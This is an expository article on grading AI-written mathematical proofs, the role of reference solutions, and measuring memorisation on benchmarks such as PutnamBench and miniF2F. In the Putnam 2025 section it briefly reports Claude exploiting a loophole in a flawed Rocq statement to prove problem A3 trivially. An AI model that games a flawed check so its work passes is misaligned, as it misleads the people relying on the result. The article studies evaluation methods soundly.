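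The same thing happens in research mathematics. Problem 5 in First Proof's second batch asked whether a certain random process has at most one invariant measure, meaning a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. It does, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave what it presented as a complete proof of this. But it misquoted a theorem that holds at almost every point as holding at every point, and the difference between the two was the central difficulty of the problem. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, all three referees rejected the proof, and a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error.

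It would have passed a comparison of conclusions. Jiang and colleagues used that kind of comparison when they ran their system Ansatz on First Proof's third batch. They had a language model check the results against the published answers, and they warn that these grades are not proof reviews.

Some graders mark the answer and the reasoning separately. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four for different kinds of faulty step. On 80 solutions that people had marked, these five judges agreed well with the human marks, while a single judge that gave an overall verdict agreed poorly.

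### What Lean's verdict leaves out

Lean would reject both the half-proof of the matrix problem and a blank page. On FrontierMath Erdős, the set of 68 open conjectures, a model one lemma short of a proof scores zero, as does a model that has made no progress. The benchmark also gives no credit for linking a conjecture to a famous open problem. Epoch AI notes that if someone proved that a conjecture implied the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, mathematicians would often treat that as the final result on the original conjecture.

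Human referees can give credit for partial progress, at least in their written comments. In First Proof's second batch, no system solved Problem 4, on metric geometry. The referees rejected ProofCouncil's attempt but wrote that it made non-trivial progress beyond the existing literature. One added that it contained some of the ideas in the author's solution, though not the most novel one. The referee needed the author's unpublished proof to make that comparison.

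Formalising a proof in Lean can help to locate a gap in it. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, describes submitting to a journal a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer suspected a hidden mistake and suggested formalising the argument. Lean accepted the reductions one by one, but to formalise the last step, Fukui had to write down a claim that the manuscript had never proved, and the whole result depended on it. A grader who gave marks for each lemma that Lean accepted would have scored the attempt highly, although the decisive part was missing.

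Lean also accepts a valid proof whether its argument is old or new. Across repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 six times and proved problem 126 four times. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom, who wrote the Epoch AI paper, think that the six disproofs contain three distinct arguments and the four proofs also contain three. They expect a proper opinion to take time, because whether two proofs are really different is partly a matter of taste.

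The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is the extreme case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of it, written with Claude, along with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Fukui recounts that the organisations behind Lean and its library certified the statement and proof within a day, before anyone had written out the argument for human readers. The proof could therefore be known to be correct before anyone outside the project could say what its main idea was.

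Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that a proof no human can properly explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This is a standard for publishing mathematics. A benchmark doesn't need it to test whether a model can prove a theorem, but does need it to support claims about how deeply the model reasons.

### Proof length

Counting lines is easy and needs no reference proof, but the count can change while the depth of the theorems does not. Five days after the release, a rewrite proved the same five theorems as Alpöge's archive in 112,827 lines instead of 17,374,215, a reduction by a factor of about 154. A proof's length sets only an upper limit on how much writing a theorem needs, since someone may later find a shorter proof.

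Gaps in Lean's library also lengthen proofs, as with the 18-page Erdős solution that took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Automatic tactics shorten them, since one line can stand for many small steps.

Large differences in proof length are still somewhat informative. Problem 6 from the 1985 International Mathematical Olympiad, with its 1,200-line proof, is surely harder to prove than a theorem that `linarith` settles alone. But the line count does not show whether those lines form a long chain of dependent steps, a long list of separate cases, or background facts that the library lacked. The longest path through the lemmas would be a better measure of dependent steps, though it also depends on the particular proof.

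Length is no better a guide in ordinary prose. First Proof limited the human solutions in its second batch to eight pages, yet the time their authors spent on them varied enormously:

| Problem | Time the authors reported | Systems that passed, of four |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (combinatorial topology) | A few hours | 4 |
| 4 (metric geometry) | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 |
| 5 (random processes) | Four to five weeks | 1 |
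| 6 (lattice theory) | Four to five months | 2 |

Only three systems really attempted Problem 6, because ProofCouncil's run failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11, but no system solved Problem 4, which had taken its author far less time. The time a person spends on a problem is therefore also a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

How much space a model gives each step can also mislead. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to work through routine parts in great detail and hurry past the hardest ones. One solution carefully justified an elementary rearrangement of d − b − 1. Tao explains that such proofs are harder to learn from because they may present hard and easy steps in the same even tone. A human author usually leaves signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that tell readers where to slow down. A reference solution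 helps a grader because it shows where at least one person found the problem difficult.

### Graders with and without a reference

The most direct comparison comes from Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Three models wrote 435 proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Six other graders, all language models, then marked the same proofs with different amounts of help. Some saw a reference solution, some a marking scheme that lists the steps worth points, some both and some neither. These are the shares of marks within one point of the experts' for four of the six:

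| What the grader saw besides the problem and proof | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49.5% | 46.5% | 36.6% | 33.5% |
| Reference solution | 65.3% | 57.0% | 39.9% | 30.3% |
| Marking scheme | 72.8% | 74.9% | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Both | 76.5% | 73.2% | 62.7% | 66.4% |

Where two experts marked the same proof, they came within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

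The reference solution alone helped the two strongest graders and made little difference to the other two. The marking scheme helped all four a great deal, but part of that gain may have arisen because the experts had used the same schemes to guide their own marking. When the researchers gave o3 a newly written scheme instead, its agreement with the experts fell. A reasonable scheme for another benchmark may therefore help its graders less. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these schemes from the reference solutions, so those graders would also need a solution to produce their own.

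With neither a solution nor a marking scheme, o3 gave weak proofs (those the experts marked 0 to 2) an average of 1.7 points too many. With both, it gave strong proofs an average of 0.8 points more than it had without them. A grader that doesn't know the solution has trouble judging how close an incomplete proof is to a full one.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made a similar comparison with newer models. They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and large disagreements weigh more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best model score without them was 0.53.

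On average, though, the extra material raised agreement by only 0.06. Some small models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did better without it because they could not follow the reference and made things up. The test should have favoured graders with the reference, since each flawed solution began as an edited copy of a reference and a grader could find some errors by comparing the two.

Judging a proof right or wrong is easier than marking it out of seven. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, gave six models only the problem and the proof. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%. The models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Accuracy depended heavily on how the instructions were worded.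 One strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because it made the model reject correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues found two common ways for a judge to miss an error. It repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or it supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. One of their remedies uses the second tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. A vote among 12 such judgements raised the smaller models' accuracy by up to 9.1%. The finished judge needs no reference solution, but the researchers developed it by using reference solutions and marking schemes to identify the errors in 140 wrong proofs, then searching for prompts that caught those errors.

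Dividing a proof into modules also helps. Barkallah and colleagues have a model rewrite the proof in their modular format and check each module separately. In one attempt at an Olympiad problem, a lemma showed that a set could not contain both d and −d. A later step took this to mean that all the set's non-zero members had the same sign, which does not follow, since 1 and −2 can both belong. The method caught this error without a reference proof. They also tested it on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had found 24 errors. For any given share of false alarms, it found more of the errors than an ordinary model judge. The sample is small, but these were research problems, which seldom have a ready-made marking scheme.

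*QED* (2026) reports another encouraging result on research problems. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 acceptances. However, a verifier whose acceptances were wrong 16% of the time would still get 17 out of 17 right about once in 20 tries, so the true error rate could be well above zero. A strict verifier may also have rejected good proofs among the other 197. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found this trade-off when it combined several verdicts. Requiring unanimity made acceptances more trustworthy, while a majority vote accepted more of the correct proofs.

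Human judges benefit from references too. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) showed its judges a reference solution whenever one was available, and let them abstain if a proof was beyond their expertise. A reference is only an aid, though, because a valid proof can use a different approach. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) instructs its judge to treat the reference as "an anchor, not the only acceptable proof".

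Without a reference, models can already give useful verdicts on whether a proof is right, but their partial marks are much less reliable, which is a problem for benchmarks of unsolved problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has four models rate incomplete solutions as trivial, nontrivial or a breakthrough, defined as overcoming a central obstacle. Without a full solution, nobody can confirm what the central obstacle is. o3's generous marks for weak proofs are a reason to treat such ratings with caution.

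### What First Proof's referees found

Unlike most graders, First Proof's referees had expert knowledge of the field and a human proof that no model could have read. For three problems in the second batch, they found model arguments that differed from the human proofs.

Problem 3 concerns a weighted sum of random yes-or-no outcomes, each a "yes" with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the sum reaches its average value with probability at least p. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, by an argument that appears to be new, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The authors had instead linked the question to a known conjecture in combinatorics and settled the question for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. A single mark for correctness would not show that ProofCouncil missed this link, which was the main idea of the human proof, or that part of its own argument was original.

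On Problem 5, ProofCouncil proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the authors did, and used a published tool in a different way. On Problem 9, three systems found three different formulas, all different from the authors'. The referees thought ProofCouncil's formula was simpler than the human one but more contrived.

In 2025, Richard Schwartz published a proof about how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band. His Problem 2 for First Proof replaced the smooth paper with flat triangles that may stretch, so a model could not simply quote the theorem. Three systems solved it, all by adapting the published argument. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness reused even the labels B, T, D and H without citing the paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background to the second half of its proof, although the first half followed it closely.

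Schwartz had written in advance that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. A correct solution can therefore be evidence of very deep reasoning or of competent adaptation, depending on what the model had read. The referees could tell which from the published paper, without needing the hidden solution. ProofCouncil's construction in the second half was new, however, and surprised the reviewers.

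All three solutions passed, because First Proof had told referees not to fail a correct and comprehensible proof for bad citations. The referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 23 of the 39 submissions. The third batch scored attribution separately.

Problem 6 shows an advantage of keeping the reference proof secret. Its authors had spent months on the problem and considered their argument rather novel. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution followed the same general strategy. If the human proof had been public, this resemblance would have suggested memorisation. Since it was unpublished, the model more likely found the strategy itself, perhaps with help from related papers.

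### From reproducing to recombining

Tao lists "the degree of contamination of the problem with prior literature" among the facts that announcements of AI results often leave out. The degrees run from reproducing a published solution to recombining known techniques, if we use the range Adamczewski and Bloom give in the Epoch AI paper.

The solutions to Problem 2 fall in between, since the main argument was known but had to be adapted. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 is closer to the far end, though it still relied on published tools, as almost all mathematics does. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, but he counts a few as real advances, including the solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.

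A reference proof does little to place a solution on this range. The grader has to search for earlier work, and the search can show that a source existed without showing that the model used it. Reused labels are strong evidence that it did, but solutions often lack such obvious signs. On Problem 1, referees noticed that two AI solutions resembled published work by the mathematician Turetsky, but they could say only that a missing citation was serious if the model had known that work. Turetsky's work also changed the estimate of the problem's depth, though the proof stayed the same. One referee remarked that an expert in that work could have solved the problem in hours, whereas the authors had needed days.

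Such searches take specialist knowledge, so correctness is often checked before novelty. One entry in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) records favourable checks of a proof but leaves its novelty and attribution to be judged separately.

### Which judgements need a reference, and who has to see it

| Question about a model's proof | What the grader needs | Does a reference have to be public? |
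|---|---|---|
| Is the formal proof valid? | The formal statement and Lean | No, and Lean needs no reference |
| Is the informal proof valid? | A competent judge; a reference helps | No |
| How far did a failed attempt get? | A reference solution, preferably with a marking scheme | No, graders can keep it private |
| Does it contain the human proof's main idea, or another one? | A reference solution | No, and secrecy makes a resemblance more informative |
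| Is the argument new? | Expert knowledge and a search of the literature | No, but the grader needs access to earlier work |
| Did the graders judge fairly? | The model's proof, the reference and the graders' reports | Yes, at least after the test |

Graders need a reference proof only to award partial credit and to compare a solution with the human idea, and they can do both with an unpublished one. Publication matters when outsiders want to check the graders' opinions, as they can with First Proof's published reports.

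Organisers who use a company's hosted model as judge have to send it the private reference solution, which carries the same risk of leakage as sending out the problems. They can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on their own computers. According to *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, the best cheap open-weight judges match the leading models on pass-or-fail verdicts at 1% to 10% of the cost.

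For PutnamBench, the main obstacle to judging depth of reasoning is that most developers have kept their provers' proofs private, not that a reference proof is missing. If those proofs were available, an expert could compare them with the public informal solutions to see whether each one uses the usual idea or a different one.

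## Do scores on benchmarks with withheld proofs reflect ability?

A prover has now solved every problem in PutnamBench, whose creators withheld the formal proofs. Some of that score could come from solutions in the models' training data, such as the informal ones on the web. To measure how much, researchers would have to test the same models on the same problems with and without published proofs, and nobody appears to have done so. The best available evidence comes from natural experiments, which are unplanned comparisons between problems a model could have memorised and problems it could not.

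### From 1 problem to 672

| Date | System | Lean problems solved | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Best method tested at release | 1 of 640 | 10 attempts per problem |
| March 2025 | Self-Play Theorem Prover | 8 of 657 | 4,096 attempts per problem |
| By November 2025 | Hilbert (Apple and UC San Diego) | 462 of 660 | – |
| 30 November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | Limit of $100 per problem; average $23 per solved problem |
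| 22 December 2025 | Aleph | 637 of 672 | Limit of $300 on the remaining problems; average $54 |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | Limit of $1,000 on the remaining problems; average $68 |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | Up to $500 more on each of the last few; average $74 |

Tsoukalas and colleagues published the first two results. Logical Intelligence, the developer of Aleph, reported the others, taking Hilbert's score from the public leaderboard.

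What counts as one attempt differs in almost every row. Self-Play Theorem Prover had 4,096 tries at each problem. Logical Intelligence launched Aleph once per problem in each run, but a successful proof took an average of six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean. Problems that Aleph failed were tried again in the next run with a higher limit. The last four added about $4,300 to a total of $45,378, and the most expensive proof cost $1,469.

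Exposure to informal solutions alone cannot explain this rise, because most of those solutions were public throughout. In March 2025, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave four general-purpose models (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek R1) one attempt at each of the 657 problems. All four scored zero, though they had probably trained on text that included Putnam solutions. Tsoukalas reported that the models' proofs looked correct but usually failed because of Lean's syntax, and that some models confused Lean 3 with Lean 4. He expected that a model that could revise its proofs using Lean's error messages could take first place. Aleph called Lean thousands of times, which suggests that such feedback accounts for much of the later progress.

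Provers' scores still differ widely. In June 2026, five months after Aleph reached 668, *Pythagoras-Prover* reported 93 of 672 for an open model with 32 billion parameters. The developers of both systems had access to the Putnam solutions on the web. Larger models memorise more, but budget and the ability to write Lean are more likely to explain most of the difference.

Memorization may still have contributed to the recent scores, because models that write Lean well can use any informal proof they have memorized. We would expect scores to rise whether memorization contributed a little or a lot.

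### The Putnam exam of December 2025

The Putnam exam of 6 December 2025 is a better test because its problems were new, so models could not have seen even informal solutions in training. Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved all 12, but it finished four of them (A5, A6, B4 and B6) after the exam ended.

The published times may leave out failed attempts. Axiom Math lists B4 at 112 minutes, which is less than a three-hour session, but AxiomProver solved it only after the exam.

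Problem A4 gives some idea of what AxiomProver could do without a solution to copy. The task is to find the smallest k for which 2,025 real k × k matrices can be arranged in a circle so that each commutes with its two neighbours and with none of the others. (Two matrices commute if their product is the same in either order.) According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), the company's mathematicians suspected that the answer was 3, but their only constructions were improvised and covered circles of up to 10 matrices.

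AxiomProver made each matrix the projection onto a unit vector in three-dimensional space. Two such projections commute only if their vectors are parallel or perpendicular, so the problem becomes finding 2,025 directions where only neighbours are perpendicular, which is much easier to picture. On A5, by contrast, AxiomProver and the mathematicians used the same natural approach.

Two other systems attempted the exam later:

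| System | Language | Problems solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | Lean | 12 of 12 | Eight within the exam time |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Lean | 12 of 12 | Built on general models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Rocq | 10 of 12 | No internet access; about $1,760 |

The Claude result comes from Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026), in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*. They give the model's training cutoff as May 2025, seven months before the exam. Lean solutions were already on GitHub when they ran the test, so they turned off web search and isolated the computer. Claude worked for 17.7 hours, divided the work among 141 subagents (copies of the model) and failed on problems A5 and B6. AxiomProver had needed extra time for those two.

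Only nine of Claude's ten proofs were valid without human help. Problem A3 is a game in which a player with no legal move loses, but the Rocq statement accidentally allowed a strategy of never moving. Claude used this loophole to prove the theorem trivially. When the researchers asked it to close the loophole, it spent about nine hours on a stronger version before concluding that the statement was flawed. They then pointed it to AxiomProver's formulation, and it found a valid proof in about an hour.

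These results are strong evidence that provers can solve Putnam problems without having seen the solutions. They also make Aleph's perfect score on PutnamBench more believable, but they don't show how much memory raises provers' scores on older problems. If a prover solves 95% of the older problems but would solve only 85% without having seen their solutions, it would still have a 14% chance of solving all 12 new ones, so a perfect score on one exam can't rule out a ten-point contribution from memory.

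The comparison would be cleaner if one system had been run on both tests under the same conditions. Aleph comes closest, because PutnamBench added the 12 new problems in December and Aleph has now solved all of them and the 660 older ones. But its scores on both groups are perfect, so there is no difference to measure, and proofs of the new problems were public long before Aleph finished the set.

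Memorization could also make proofs cheaper without changing the score, since a prover that has memorized the main idea needs less searching. Aleph's cost per problem ranged from $0.09 to $1,469, which leaves plenty of room for such an effect. Logical Intelligence could look for it by comparing Aleph's costs on the 2025 problems with its costs on older problems of similar difficulty.

Human choices also complicate the comparison. After Liu (2026) announced the system's result in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Joseph Myers asked who had chosen the different budgets for different problems and a special method for A5. Myers argued that the result would be closer to a collaboration between humans and AI if people had adjusted these settings after watching earlier attempts fail. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets only after the proofs were finished, and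 that the agent had devised the method for A5 itself. Liu did not say in that reply whether the team had fixed the system's design before the exam.

In a reply to Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, Myers recommends that several systems each make many independent attempts at new competition problems, even if the systems will probably solve them all. This would give much more information than one proof per problem, because researchers could count how often each approach appears and how long it takes, and compare the results with the range of solutions that human contestants find.

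### miniF2F, whose proofs were online

miniF2F shows what happens to a benchmark when formal proofs accumulate in public. Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024), in *miniCTX*, found full solutions on GitHub for at least 84 of the 244 problems in its test half. The benchmark's own repository contained 72 of them, written in Lean 3 but easy to translate to Lean 4. The other 12 were IMO problems, out of 19 in the test half. Since nearly all modern language models train on public GitHub code, Hu and colleagues considered the risk of contamination serious.

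By a rough calculation, those 84 public proofs added at most about nine points to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score, if the problems with public proofs were as hard as the rest. In 2025, the model solved 82.4% of the test half, or about 201 problems, with 32 attempts per problem. Even if it recalled all 84 proofs, it must have solved about 117 of the other 160 problems, or 73%. The limit could be higher than nine points, because more proofs may have gone online before the model's training ended.

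The later paper *Pythagoras-Prover* tested provers on altered versions of the miniF2F test problems. A language model had simplified, generalised or reworded the problems, or turned parts of their proofs into separate problems. Every prover tested scored lower on the altered set than on the original. Memorisation of the originals could explain some of the drop, but a generalised theorem can also be harder to prove. The ranking of provers on the altered set is even less reliable as a sign of which ones had memorised problems, because the researchers had trained their own models on variants made by the same procedure.

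Scores are much higher on miniF2F than on PutnamBench, probably more because miniF2F is easier than because its public proofs have leaked. Most of miniF2F is school-level mathematics. The 32-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover solves 93.0% of miniF2F and 13.8% of PutnamBench, and *Goedel-Architect* (2026) lists ByteDance's Seed-Prover at 99.6% and 50.4%. Seed-Prover also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, which are harder than most of miniF2F, so its miniF2F score cannot be mainly recall.

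Claude Opus 4.6 shows no sign of a drop on new problems either. Baudart and colleagues first ran it on a Rocq version of miniF2F, where it solved 81% of the test half using only the Rocq compiler. With better tools, it then solved 83% of the much harder Putnam exam. The tools and the effort spent on each problem seem to have mattered more here than the age of the problems.

miniF2F remained useful for several years even though its proofs were public, but it stopped separating the best provers sooner than PutnamBench did. *Ax-Prover* (2025) called miniF2F saturated in October 2025, when PutnamBench was still hard for most provers. The difference in difficulty would be enough to explain why miniF2F saturated first.

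### The same models on old and new contests

Testing one model on problems from before and after its training cutoff removes the differences between systems. Ma and colleagues did this with the 145 competition problems they had used to study graders. These are the experts' average marks out of 7:

| Model | Problems from before the cutoff | Problems from after the cutoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
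| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.73 (116 problems) | 1.72 (29 problems) | 1.0 |
| o3 | 3.02 (92 problems) | 2.59 (53 problems) | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.95 (98 problems) | 1.55 (47 problems) | 0.4 |

Ma and colleagues interpret the gaps as signs of contamination, but part of Gemini's gap comes from the mix of contests. Its older group of problems includes 36 from the Putnam, on which it did better than average, and its newer group includes none. Without the Putnam problems, the gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.8.

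Results vary widely between contests. On the six problems of the 2025 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, which were new to both models, o3 averaged 5.2 marks and Gemini 1.0. That was 1.5 marks higher for o3 than on earlier years' problems, and 2.1 lower for Gemini. On the newer Putnam problems, o3 did slightly worse than on the older ones, while DeepSeek-R1 did better (3.42 against 2.63). With so few problems per contest, small differences between the averages are weak evidence of memorisation.

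*MathArena* corrects for differences in difficulty between the 2024 and 2025 AIME by comparing models' scores with those of human contestants at the same rank in each year. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher. This is better evidence of contamination than uncorrected scores, though the change in difficulty may not be the same for models as for humans.

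*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) reports a larger gap but attributes most of it to unfinished reasoning. It tested a model with a July 2024 training cutoff, which scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 2025 exam. The model reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones. Its conclusions were correct 90.3% and 100% of the time, respectively. Of the problems it left unfinished, it still got 6.6% of the older ones right but none of the new ones, which the paper considers a likely trace of memorised answers.

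That trace accounts for only about 2.5 points of the older score. However, a model that remembers part of a solution may also finish its reasoning sooner, so memory could partly explain the higher completion rate on older problems. The paper's explanation, that the 2025 problems were harder or less familiar, is plausible, but that effect is difficult to separate from the effect of memory.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) also points to possible contamination, because Qwen3 models did well on MATH-500 and a 2023 AMC set but far worse on AIME 2025. The AIME is harder than either, so the drop is weak evidence of contamination.

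*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) looked for contamination across 90 models. It used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its score on the 2025 AIME, then checked whether models released after the exam scored higher than predicted. They did, slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The test would miss a modest effect, especially since a model released after the exam may have finished training before the exam took place.

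Some prover developers now report results on new exams alongside PutnamBench. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) adds the 2025 IMO and Putnam, and *Goedel-Architect* adds the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after the training cutoff of every model in its system. These results are useful for detecting a large drop in performance, but each Olympiad has only six problems, so one problem changes the score by about 17 percentage points.

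### Publishing half of the proofs

Benchmark builders could test this directly by publishing the proofs for a random half of a new set of problems and comparing later models' scores on the two halves. A few studies have already run similar experiments by deliberately leaking benchmark material into training data.

Singh comes closest, since for each programming task in that experiment, one model had trained on the answer and one had not. The tasks were artificial, though, and the leaked facts were much shorter than proofs. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into pre-training data at several rates. For questions repeated 144 times, the effect on accuracy was still statistically significant after long further training. It was also significant at the lowest rate, but not at the rates in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions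 differed systematically. A split release would also have to avoid this problem.

*CleanScore* (2026) leaked some GSM8K questions to a model, then examined 25 that the model newly answered correctly. Its accuracy on fresh versions of those questions had risen by 40 percentage points, but most of this rise came from how the questions were selected. Questions that improve by chance in one wording are likely to improve in a similar wording too. Scores for a split release should therefore include every problem in both halves, even those that no model solves.

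*Excess Separability* recommends that every benchmark reserve a random fraction of its items when it is built, for separate release or for sharing on request. It notes that MATH and three other widely used benchmarks have no such reserve. Its aim is to help auditors detect contamination, but the same idea works for proofs:

1. The builders write new problems in Lean, with a formal and an informal proof of each, and keep everything private.
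2. They run existing provers on the problems and group them into pairs with similar topics and difficulty.
3. For each pair, they toss a coin to decide which problem's proofs to publish.
4. They release all the statements at once, along with the proofs for the chosen half.
5. They test models whose training ended before the release and models whose training ended well after it, with the same tools and budgets and no internet access.

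The effect of publication is then

(P₂ − W₂) − (P₁ − W₁)

where P is the score on problems with published proofs, W is the score on those with withheld proofs, and the numbers 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later models. Suppose the earlier models solve 30% of the published half and 32% of the withheld half, while the later ones solve 60% and 52%. The effect is 8 − (−2) = 10 points. The other 20 points of improvement on the withheld half come from better models, or from training on the statements, which are public for both halves.

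The experiment would need many problems. If provers solve about half of them, the smallest difference between the halves that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

where n is the number of problems in each half. A benchmark the size of PutnamBench, with 336 problems per half, could detect a difference of about 11 points. Detecting 5 points would take more than 3,000 problems in total. Close pairing and repeated attempts would reduce the number, but the 30 problems that First Proof used in 2026 would be far too few.

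Proofs for the withheld half would be hard to keep offline, since other people could solve those problems and post their solutions while developers were training the next models. The builders should still compare the halves as first assigned, because dropping every withheld problem whose proof appeared online would probably remove the easier ones and make publishing proofs seem to raise scores more than it did.

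Training on the published proofs could also improve models on the problems whose proofs are withheld. In an experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on half of a set of story puzzles raised scores on both halves equally, by at least 20 points. A split release would have shown no difference between the halves. To detect this kind of improvement, the builders would need a third group of problems whose statements, as well as proofs, they kept private until the test.

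The problems would also have to be hard enough that the later models couldn't solve them all, because perfect scores on both sets, with and without published proofs, would hide any effect on the number solved. The builders could partly solve this by recording the cost of each proof. If the later models solved everything but spent half as much on the problems with published proofs, the experiment would still have measured an advantage.
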